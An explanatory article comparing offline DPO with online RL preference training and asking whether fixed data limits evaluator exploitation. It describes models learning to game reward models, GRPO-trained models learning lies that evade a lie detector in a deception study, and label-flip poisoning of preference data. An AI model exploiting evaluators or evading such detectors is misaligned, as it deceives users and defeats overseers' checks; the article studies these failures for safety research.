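# Whether offline preference optimization is safer because it exploits evaluators less

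## How online and offline preference training differ

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers use comparisons between responses to shape how the model answers. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually also learned to imitate a set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning), but it hasn't been taught which of two passable answers is better. Developers run preference training in two main ways. In offline training, they collect a fixed set of compared responses and then train on it. In online training, the model writes new responses as it learns, and an evaluator judges them as they come. An evaluator is anything that judges responses, whether a human rater, a model that assigns scores, an AI judge that picks a winner, or an automatic check such as a program that compares a math answer with the answer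 key.

Some people think offline training is safer because the model never submits new responses for judgment, so it cannot search for ones that fool the judge. Whether this is true depends on details that are often unclear from the methods' usual names.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the evaluator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the pair does not record the reason, which could have been the name,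 the caution or the length.

To turn such records into something a computer can optimize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

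If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only relative scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to score the preferred response in each pair above the other. The trained model can score any response, including responses quite unlike the ones the raters saw.

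### The objective, its solution and DPO

The classic next step is reinforcement learning (RL) against the reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

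averaged over prompts. The first term rewards high scores. The second charges for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

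This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives this distribution by rewriting the objective as the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

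The optimal model depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The optimal model then gives B 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 94% with $\beta = 0.2$. The shift towards B is the same whether B is actually better or the reward model overrates it for being longer.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RL approaches it by sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes another route, which starts by solving the formula for the reward:

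$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\!\Big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,\Big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as one takes the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains involves only the trained model and the reference model. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

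$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those made less likely. The language model thus also serves as a reward model, which Lambert says people often misunderstand. Dropping the separate reward model therefore does not remove the imperfect, learned proxy for what raters want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes post-training in general as learning such a proxy "either explicitly or implicitly".

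DPO and similar methods that train directly on preference pairs are called direct alignment methods. Two others, IPO and SLiC, recur in the experiments. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the same difference of log-ratios as DPO and penalizes its squared distance from a fixed target, which discourages the difference from growing without limit. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops increasing the difference once it passes a set margin.

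### One training step of each kind

In a step of offline DPO, the training program draws a batch of stored response pairs, and the model generates no new responses. The program computes the probability that the current model and the reference model each assign to the two responses in a pair, then adjusts the current model's weights to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. At the first step, the current model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair counts equally. Later, pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly count. The evaluator labeled the pairs before the first update and does not evaluate the responses that the model would produce as training changes it.

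Each step of online RL starts with only prompts. The current model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the program subtracts the group's average score from each, so the update makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The program usually estimates the KL penalty on these fresh responses too. The updated model then writes the next batch, so if the reward model overrates some kind of response, the next batch contains more of it and the reward model scores it highly again.

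In the standard online pipeline, human raters finish their work before training begins, just as they do for offline DPO, and a reward model then scores responses in their place. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reward model learned from one set of responses, often from another language model, but must judge a different set that shifts during training. The process is online with respect to the reward model, but it uses human judgments collected in advance, as an offline dataset does.

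### The loss, the source and the renewal of responses

"DPO" and "RL" each refer to a combination of a loss function, a source of training responses, and a schedule for updating those responses. Developers can choose these separately, although people often compare DPO and RL as if each were a single choice.

Online and offline preference training differ first in where the responses come from. The original DPO recipe is to sample both responses from the reference model and have humans label them, but Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would rather reuse public datasets, and many do. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, the preferred responses came from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. Such text can be quite unlike what the model being trained would write. When Guo and colleagues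 tested this with GPT-2 Large as the model to be trained, it assigned clearly lower probability to summaries written by PaLM 2 S than to its own. Even a dataset of the model's own responses becomes outdated, since the model changes with the first update.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how often training responses are renewed with a single number, $s$, which counts the training updates between each time the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. Offline training is $s = \infty$ and fully online training is $s = 1$. Semi-online training falls in between: the model writes a round of responses, an evaluator judges them, and training continues on them until the next round. The team ran the DPO loss on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at both extremes and at intermediate values from 5 to 100, using a reward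 model as the evaluator for everyday requests and an answer checker for mathematics. They also ran GRPO online. The two losses performed about equally well online, whereas DPO gave clearly different results offline and online. This suggests that the age of the responses matters more than the choice of loss, and that comparing offline DPO with online RL is weak evidence about the effect of either factor alone.

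Online DPO itself is simple. In the version that Guo and colleagues built, each step goes as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt, and the current model writes two responses to it.
2. An AI judge, here the large version of Google's PaLM 2, compares the two. It sees them in both orders, and the program averages the results, because such judges tend to favour one position.
3. The program applies the ordinary DPO loss to the resulting pair and updates the model.

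IPO and SLiC fit into the third step equally well. The judge is an AI to save money, because the model's behaviour visibly changed only after about 2,000 steps, which took some 256,000 samples.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) did the same for IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. The loss stays the same, but the two responses come from the current model instead of a fixed distribution, and this changes the solution. Offline IPO leads to a model whose responses tend to beat those in the fixed data, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Online IPO leads to a Nash equilibrium, where the model is a best response to itself. For DPO, by contrast, they found that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the KL-penalized optimum given above is a stationary point of both the online and offline versions. With unlimited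 data on every possible response, the two could therefore settle on the same model and inherit the same errors from the same evaluator. Any protection that offline DPO offers must come from the ways real training falls short of that ideal, above all from which responses the evaluator judged.

| Method | Loss | Who writes the responses | Renewal | Evaluator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO | Reference model or other models | Never | Verdicts before training only |
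| Semi-online DPO | DPO | A recent copy of the trained model | Every $s$ updates | Judges each new round |
| Online DPO | DPO | The current model | Every update | Judges each new pair |
| Online IPO | IPO | The current model | Every update | Judges each new pair |
| Online RL with GRPO | Score-weighted | The current model | Usually every update | Scores each new response |

### Exploitation, overoptimization and safety

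True quality means how good a response is by the standard the developers care about, regardless of the evaluator's score. It is hard to measure because careful human judgment is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a substitute that later experiments have copied. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

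The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For RL, the gold score followed the curve $d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs, so it peaked at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Overoptimization is the fall beyond that peak, where further training against an imperfect signal makes true quality worse.

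A model exploits its evaluator when it produces responses that the evaluator rates above their true quality, because training favoured that error. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far this has gone. The gap can open long before true quality falls. Suppose the evaluator's score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Selecting for higher scores then raises true quality by half a point, on average, for each point of score, so the model improves while also exploiting the noise.

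A method that exploits its evaluator less is not necessarily safer. Exploitation concerns the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score, while safety concerns what the model does when people use it. Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. RL showed the larger gap early on but went on to reach the higher peak in gold score. A model that skips preference training exploits no evaluator, but it keeps every fault it started with. Offline training can also leave faults in place without any exploitation. If no pair in the dataset bears on some dangerous kind of request, the model may go on answering such requests much as it did before.

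## The argument that fixed data limits exploitation

The safety case for offline training rests on a feedback loop that online training has and offline training lacks:

1. In online training, the evaluator judges responses that the current model has just written.
2. Every evaluator overrates some responses.
3. When the model happens to write an overrated response, the update makes that response, and others like it, more likely.
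4. Later batches therefore contain more such responses, the evaluator overrates them again, and the model moves further towards them.
5. In offline training, the model can learn from errors in the stored verdicts, but its own new responses never reach the evaluator, so training cannot uncover further errors and amplify them.
6. A model trained offline should therefore exploit its evaluator less.

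Another common argument is that a fixed dataset gives developers more control. They can read it and remove what they don't like before training on it, and the model can't change it. In online training, the model writes most of the data as it trains, so developers can't review that data before training begins.

Few people dispute that evaluators make mistakes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, calls a reward model's accuracy a proxy for a proxy, because the model learns from data that only partly captures what people want. It is less clear how much of the resulting damage depends on the online training loop, and whether DPO avoids that damage simply by being offline.

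### A one-in-a-million exploit

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million samples. The evaluator scores it ten points above every other response, although it is no better than they are. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $p = 10^{-6}$ for the exploit and a score of zero for everything else, the exploit's share is

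$$\pi^*(\text{exploit}) = \frac{p\,e^{10/\beta}}{p\,e^{10/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is about 22,000 and the exploit gets about 2% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is about 485 million and the exploit gets 99.8%. The jump is so large because the KL penalty for favoring a rare response scales with $\beta$. A model that always gave this response would incur a penalty of $\beta \ln(10^6)$, or $13.8\beta$ points. At $\beta = 1$ that exceeds the ten points the exploit gains, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it is only 6.9. The optimum gives the exploit half of the probability at a $\beta$ of about 0.72.

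This describes what the objective favours, but training on samples moves towards the exploit only if it appears among them. A million samples from the reference model have a 63% chance of including it at least once, and 100,000 fixed responses have about a 10% chance. A run of 256,000 samples, like the one by Guo and colleagues, has about a 23% chance.

Part of this gap is a matter of quantity, since a fixed set of a million responses would also contain the exploit 63% of the time. But online training also makes the exploit more likely after the model first finds it. Suppose each find doubles the exploit's probability. The model then needs a million samples on average to find it once, another 500,000 to find it again, then 250,000, and so on, so the exploit dominates the model's responses after about two million samples. In a fixed dataset of 50,000 pairs, the exploit would stay in a single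 pair however long training ran. That pair would record that the exploit won, but not that it won by ten points.

### Errors that the fixed data already contains

The example assumes that the evaluator doesn't also overrate answers similar to the exploit. But many errors are a matter of degree. An evaluator that overrates flattery will probably score a slightly flattering answer above a plain one, and a very flattering answer above both. Online training can then move step by step from answers the reference model often gives to answers it would almost never give, without first having to sample one of those rare answers by chance.

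A graded error also appears throughout a fixed dataset. If the evaluator overrates some feature that 10% of responses have, then 100,000 responses contain about 10,000 examples of it, which is plenty for offline training to learn to favor the feature. Fixed data therefore protects better against rare, isolated errors than against common ones.

According to an argument that has circulated on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used online RL algorithm) both favour responses that look better than they are, because raters choose between responses using their own judgment. For example, a rater who asks how to make money may prefer confident advice that would lose it. The advice only has to seem good until the rater chooses it, and once that choice is in the data, keeping the data fixed does not correct the mistake.

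The same argument gives more reason for optimism about elaborate schemes to gain power. Training would have to reward such a scheme at every stage of its development, and raters who recognized the scheme would not reward it. This is less reassuring when a reward model replaces the raters, because it may generalize badly and reward responses that no rater would have chosen.

### What the evaluator has to get right

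In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Roger Dearnaley (2025) describes RL as adversarial because a learner seeks high ratings while a rater tries to ensure that only good behaviour earns them. In online RL, the learner controls which responses get rated, so it can find the rater's mistakes wherever they are, and the rater has to be reliable everywhere. In offline RL, the rater has to be reliable only on the responses in the dataset, which is easier. Dearnaley thinks online RL is worse, but he considers both methods dangerously prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes for it.

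He ranks supervised training on labeled examples as the safest of the three. It rewards a model for matching its data, so a dataset that is 99% good and 1% bad should produce a model that behaves well about 99% of the time. It doesn't push the model to seek out the bad 1% and do more of it. However, *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* traces faults such as pride, jealousy and trolling to the copying done in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than to DPO or RL.

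Dearnaley's ranking lists DPO in passing under fine-tuning, together with supervised training. But he trusts supervised training because its loss makes the model copy the distribution of its data. The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so a model can lower the loss without coming to resemble the dataset as a whole. DPO is a way of solving the KL-penalized reward problem from fixed data, which puts it closer to offline RL. Dearnaley's warning about offline RL therefore applies to DPO: the trained model's responses differ from the ones the evaluator rated, so the shift that online RL undergoes during training happens later, when people use the model.

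Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI safety, has replied that very capable systems may need RL regardless of which method is easier to supervise.

Dearnaley's case for inspection is similar to his case for offline rating. Tools that filter or label a dataset need to work only on what is in it. If the finished model misbehaves, developers can look for the examples that caused this, edit them and train again. Inspection works well for faults that occur often enough to notice, but someone who reads a random 1,000 of 100,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing any particular one.

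Reading the responses will not reveal tampering with the labels, either. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker leaves every response unchanged and only reverses which one in a pair is labelled as preferred. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer offline training towards a model of the attacker's choice by flipping the labels on a small, carefully selected subset of pairs. An inspector would have to judge the pairs again to catch the flipped labels. Online feedback can be attacked too, so this limit on inspection is not a reason to prefer online training.

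### Imitating good text instead of maximizing a score

Dearnaley builds on an experiment that applied feedback during pretraining and did not use DPO. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Automatic scorers rated the training text sentence by sentence, or line by line for code. One scorer detected offensive language, one detected personal information, and one checked Python code against a style guide.

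Their most successful method was conditional training. It puts a "good" tag before each text segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the others, then trains the model to predict the tagged text in the ordinary way. To get good text, users prompt the trained model with the "good" tag. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 under standard pretraining.

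The team hypothesizes several reasons why conditional training might be safer than RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for RL against a reward model). Conditional training teaches a model what high-scoring text looks like without pushing it to get the highest score possible, so the model should exploit the scorer less. It is also purely offline, so the model cannot affect its own training data. In RLHF the model learns from text it has generated. The team thinks this makes it more likely that the model's behaviour will shift the data it later learns from, or that a capable model will act to steer how training changes it. The team concedes that RLHF would probably need fewer examples to produce a useful assistant.

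The experiments don't test these hypotheses. The toxicity scores come from the same classifier that tagged the training text, so they would look just as good if the model had learned to exploit that classifier. The experiments also don't include a comparison with online training. Korbak and colleagues tried RL with a KL penalty but left those runs out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

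Their other results also show that training offline is not enough on its own. Two offline RL methods, which give high-scoring segments more weight in training, reduced undesirable text only slightly and made the models significantly less capable. The team also had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained with each of the feedback methods still had weaknesses, and the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

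The hypothesis about maximizing is easier to assess, because the team compares conditional training to a method with a known guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces quantilization, Jessica Taylor's proposed alternative to maximizing a goal that may be badly specified. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by the proxy score, keeps a top fraction such as 10%, and picks one of those at random.

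Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $q$ for the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Discarding the rest and rescaling can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most $1/q$:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose each action does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. Since no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, no matter how badly the score misjudges particular actions.

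A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% would choose the one-in-a-million exploit at most one time in 10,000. Conditional training has a similar limit. For toxicity, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" tag, so a model that learned the tagged text perfectly would write any given sentence at most 20 times as often as it appears in the training text. A one-in-a-million exploit would rise to at most one in 50,000. The KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the same exploit a probability of 99.8%, whether developers try to reach that optimum online or offline. Conditional training therefore looks safe here mostly because of its objective, which DPO does not share.

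The KL penalty also keeps a model close to a trusted one, so it can look like similar protection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that the important part of Taylor's work was the proof that quantilization is optimal when one knows a safe policy but knows nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative. Carey shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the score can overrate actions without limit but underrate them only by a bounded amount. If the bound is on overrating instead, either plain imitation or plain maximization gives a better guarantee. If neither error is bounded, only imitation has any guarantee.

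In Carey's experiments on modified versions of two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, RL agents got high proxy scores but low true scores. The pinball agent, for example, trapped the ball bouncing between two bumpers. Quantilizers got higher true scores than the RL agents in all three environments. But they clearly beat plain imitation on only one of the control tasks, and only when they kept the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other control task and on pinball, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

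The guarantee also depends on having a trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the reference model, which has its own faults. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors multiply. If each of ten successive choices can become 20 times as likely, a particular sequence can become about ten trillion times as likely.

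Limits of this kind also reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses limiting how hard an AI system optimizes when people use it, on the theory that finding a way to game the reward takes more optimization than finding the behaviour the developers want. But the paper predicts a significant loss of performance and expresses doubt that the approach would be worthwhile.

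### Why the objective itself gives no protection

DPO's objective is much closer to that of online RL than to conditional training, and under ideal conditions the two lead to exactly the same model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for two procedures that start from the same preference pairs. One fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs online RL against it with a KL penalty. The other runs DPO on the pairs directly. With $\beta = 1$, the proof goes roughly as follows:

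1. To fit the reward model, one looks for the function $r$ that minimizes the sum of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs. Call the best one $\hat r$.
2. DPO minimizes the same sum, with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$.
3. Suppose the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. Both procedures then search the same set by the same criterion and arrive at the same function, so $\hat r = \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
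4. Online RL aims for the model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r}$. Substituting for $\hat r$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$.

RL thus uses a lot of computation to reach the model that DPO finds directly. This result holds only if both procedures optimize perfectly and the network can represent the best possible solution to the DPO problem. It holds even if the dataset is small and has poor coverage, with pairs that don't represent the responses the trained model will give.

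This is a problem for the safety argument. Suppose a reward model fitted to the pairs overrates a worthless response by ten points. Under the theorem's conditions, DPO's implicit reward contains the same error, and DPO gives that response the same probability as online RL would. The DPO loss has no penalty for responses that no evaluator has seen.

The proof assumes that each problem has a single best solution. When there are several, the theorem only implies that DPO and online RL have the same set of best solutions. With real data there are usually several, because the preference pairs do not directly constrain responses outside them. Two reward functions can fit every pair equally well and still score a response differently if nobody compared it. A DPO run and an RL run may therefore reach different solutions from that set, and only one of them may use a particular exploit. But the objective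 gives no reason to expect DPO to be the one that avoids it.

Any protection must therefore come from limited data or limited search, and which of the two matters depends on the evaluator. Limited data protects the model when the evaluator exists independently of the dataset, as a human rater, an AI judge or an automatic check does. Such an evaluator might overrate a response that appears in none of the dataset's pairs. Offline training never receives that mistaken rating, but online training can if the model generates the response.

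The case is different when the reward model is fitted to the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling new responses can't add any information about what people prefer, because the reward model is based only on those pairs. Sampling can still lead training towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Offline DPO can't search for high scores in this way and moves towards such responses only as a side effect of fitting the pairs, so any protection in this case comes from limited search.

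Relaxing the ideal conditions can favour either DPO or RL. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) considers networks that cannot represent everything they need to. If the reward model cannot capture people's true preferences but the language model can represent the best policy, DPO still reaches that policy, while RL may not because it optimizes a faulty reward. If the language model is the limited one, RL does at least as well as DPO. DPO also uses scarce data less efficiently than RL. DPO's advantage in the first case comes from avoiding a faulty reward model, and would not help if the evaluator that labeled the pairs was wrong.

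In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, online training did better than offline training on the same preference data, so real training departs from the ideal. Researchers therefore have to measure how far each kind of training exploits a flawed evaluator.

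## Experiments in which both kinds of training face the same flawed evaluator

To test the safety argument fairly, researchers have to train models both ways with the same flawed evaluator, then check independently how much each model has exploited the flaw. Few experiments do this, and the most direct one uses a lie detector that misses some lies.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a way to save money on human labels. It assumes that cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice it, while expensive raters notice lies and reject them. Developers train a lie detector on a small set of answers that the expensive raters have checked, then run it on all the other answers. They send only the flagged answers to the expensive raters. The cheap raters label the rest, so they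 reward the lies that the detector misses.

The experiment used DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples built for it. Each contains a briefing for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the briefing. In one example, the briefing includes an internal log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the other denies it.

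The detector is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data and could adjust its threshold to catch anywhere from about 35% of lies to nearly all of them. They replaced the raters with a formula that gives an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores mean that an undetected lie beats a truthful answer 73% of the time and a detected lie beats one 12% of the time, although the paper gives 5% for the detected lie.

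DPO and GRPO started from the same fine-tuned model and the same labelled pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave first fitted a reward model to the pairs. The language model then generated eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The detector was not used after the labelling. GPT-4o classified the trained models' answers as deceptive or not, matching human judgments 91% of the time.

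When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the GRPO models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, and most of those answers got past the detector. The DPO models gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, and their deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. In samples of 100 answers, a GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93, and a DPO model trained with an 82% detector lied in 15. But a GRPO model trained with a 95% detector lied in only 8, so online training led to frequent lying here only when the detector was mediocre. Before this training, the Llama model lied 22% of the time, typically when the briefing described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie or when the lie was harmless.

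### Why GRPO learned to lie and DPO mostly didn't

The scores themselves show what the GRPO models must have learned. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector scores on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

A truthful answer scores 1, so indiscriminate lying scores higher on average only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. Such lying would average 0.29 with the 57% detector and −0.1 with a 70% detector. The GRPO models lied under such detectors anyway, which makes sense only if they had learned to distinguish the lies that the detector misses from those it catches.

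The DPO models apparently hadn't. With a 70% detector, lies win about 30% of the labelled pairs (12% of the comparisons with caught lies and 73% of the rest). A model that learns only this average tendency will mostly tell the truth. Cundy and Gleave's explanation for the difference is roughly that GRPO gets scores for eight attempts at the same prompt, which makes it easy to identify what earns a high score, whereas DPO gets a single pair per prompt, which makes it hard to isolate the feature that mattered. They also note that the DPO models' deception rate stayed much closer to the share of pairs that lies won than the GRPO models' rate did.

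This is good evidence that limited search can protect a model, since the reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO. The best model under either method's objective tells lies that go undetected. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the GRPO runs, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. DPO was more honest because it ended further from that optimum than GRPO did.

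Online training was more prone to producing deceptive models when the reward model was better. Cundy and Gleave also trained a reward model on the exact scores of the answers, instead of only on which answer won. With this model, GRPO kept producing deceptive models until the detector caught about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% with the usual reward model. (Elsewhere the paper puts the threshold for the usual model at 70% to 75%, so the size of the shift is uncertain.) The improved reward model had learned the labelling errors more precisely, and GRPO could exploit them.

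### What the lie-detector study leaves open

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO's results depended heavily on the KL penalty. A strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one ($\beta$ below 0.05) led to about 90% undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. DPO's deception rate stayed below 10% even at very low $\beta$, which Cundy and Gleave take as a sign of a fundamental difference between the two kinds of training. However, they varied $\beta$ for DPO only with the 90% detector, where GRPO wasn't very sensitive to it either, so DPO with a weak penalty and a 70% detector remains untested.

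The study doesn't compare the two methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model, so part of the reason GRPO exploited the labels more may be that it moved further from that model. The study also doesn't match the amount of training, since GRPO ran for 150,000 sampled answers and DPO for two passes over the stored pairs.

The DPO loss also had two additions. One directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, as supervised training would, and the other allows for 5% of the labels being wrong. Both could make a model less likely to fit odd patterns in the labels. The study has no run of online DPO with the same additions, so it cannot separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the loss. It also didn't measure the quality of the answers apart from their honesty, so it is unclear whether DPO's lower deception rate came with answers that were worse in other ways.

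### Bold text and bullet lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison in *From Lists to Emojis*, though the evaluator's fault is more trivial. They test offline DPO against iterative DPO, which is semi-online, and against PPO.

They first created a reward model that overrates formatting. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, removing the examples that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. A reward model trained without the added pairs favoured the version with a list 51% of the time, close to indifference. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset, or about 100 pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

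The comparison between training methods used a reward model trained on data in which 0.7% of pairs were biased toward bold text and 1.4% toward lists. It favoured bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%. All three methods started from a version of Llama-3-8B with only supervised fine-tuning. For offline DPO, this starting model wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Iterative DPO covered the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with the latest model writing the responses in each round. Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of queries to the reward model.

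| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit the bias more, and the difference is very large for bold text. Offline DPO raised the frequency of bold text by about 4 percentage points, iterative DPO by 27 and PPO by 22. After its first round, which used only 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO was about as biased as offline DPO was with 60,000. The gap between them came from the later rounds, which used responses from the updated models.

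The gap is much smaller for lists. Offline DPO raised their frequency by 18 points, compared with 20 for PPO and 29 for iterative DPO. The reward model favoured lists about as often as bold text, so the strength of the bias doesn't explain the smaller gap. A more likely reason is that the starting model already used lists in 27% of its responses and bold text in fewer than one in 250. The 300,000 responses sampled for offline DPO would have contained some 80,000 with lists but only about 1,100 with bold text. Fixed data protected much better against the rare feature than the common one, as the argument about graded errors predicts.

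Some of the increase in lists may not come from the added pairs. When the team trained a different Llama model with offline DPO, even the reward model without added pairs led it to use more lists and bold text. The main comparison has no run with that reward model.

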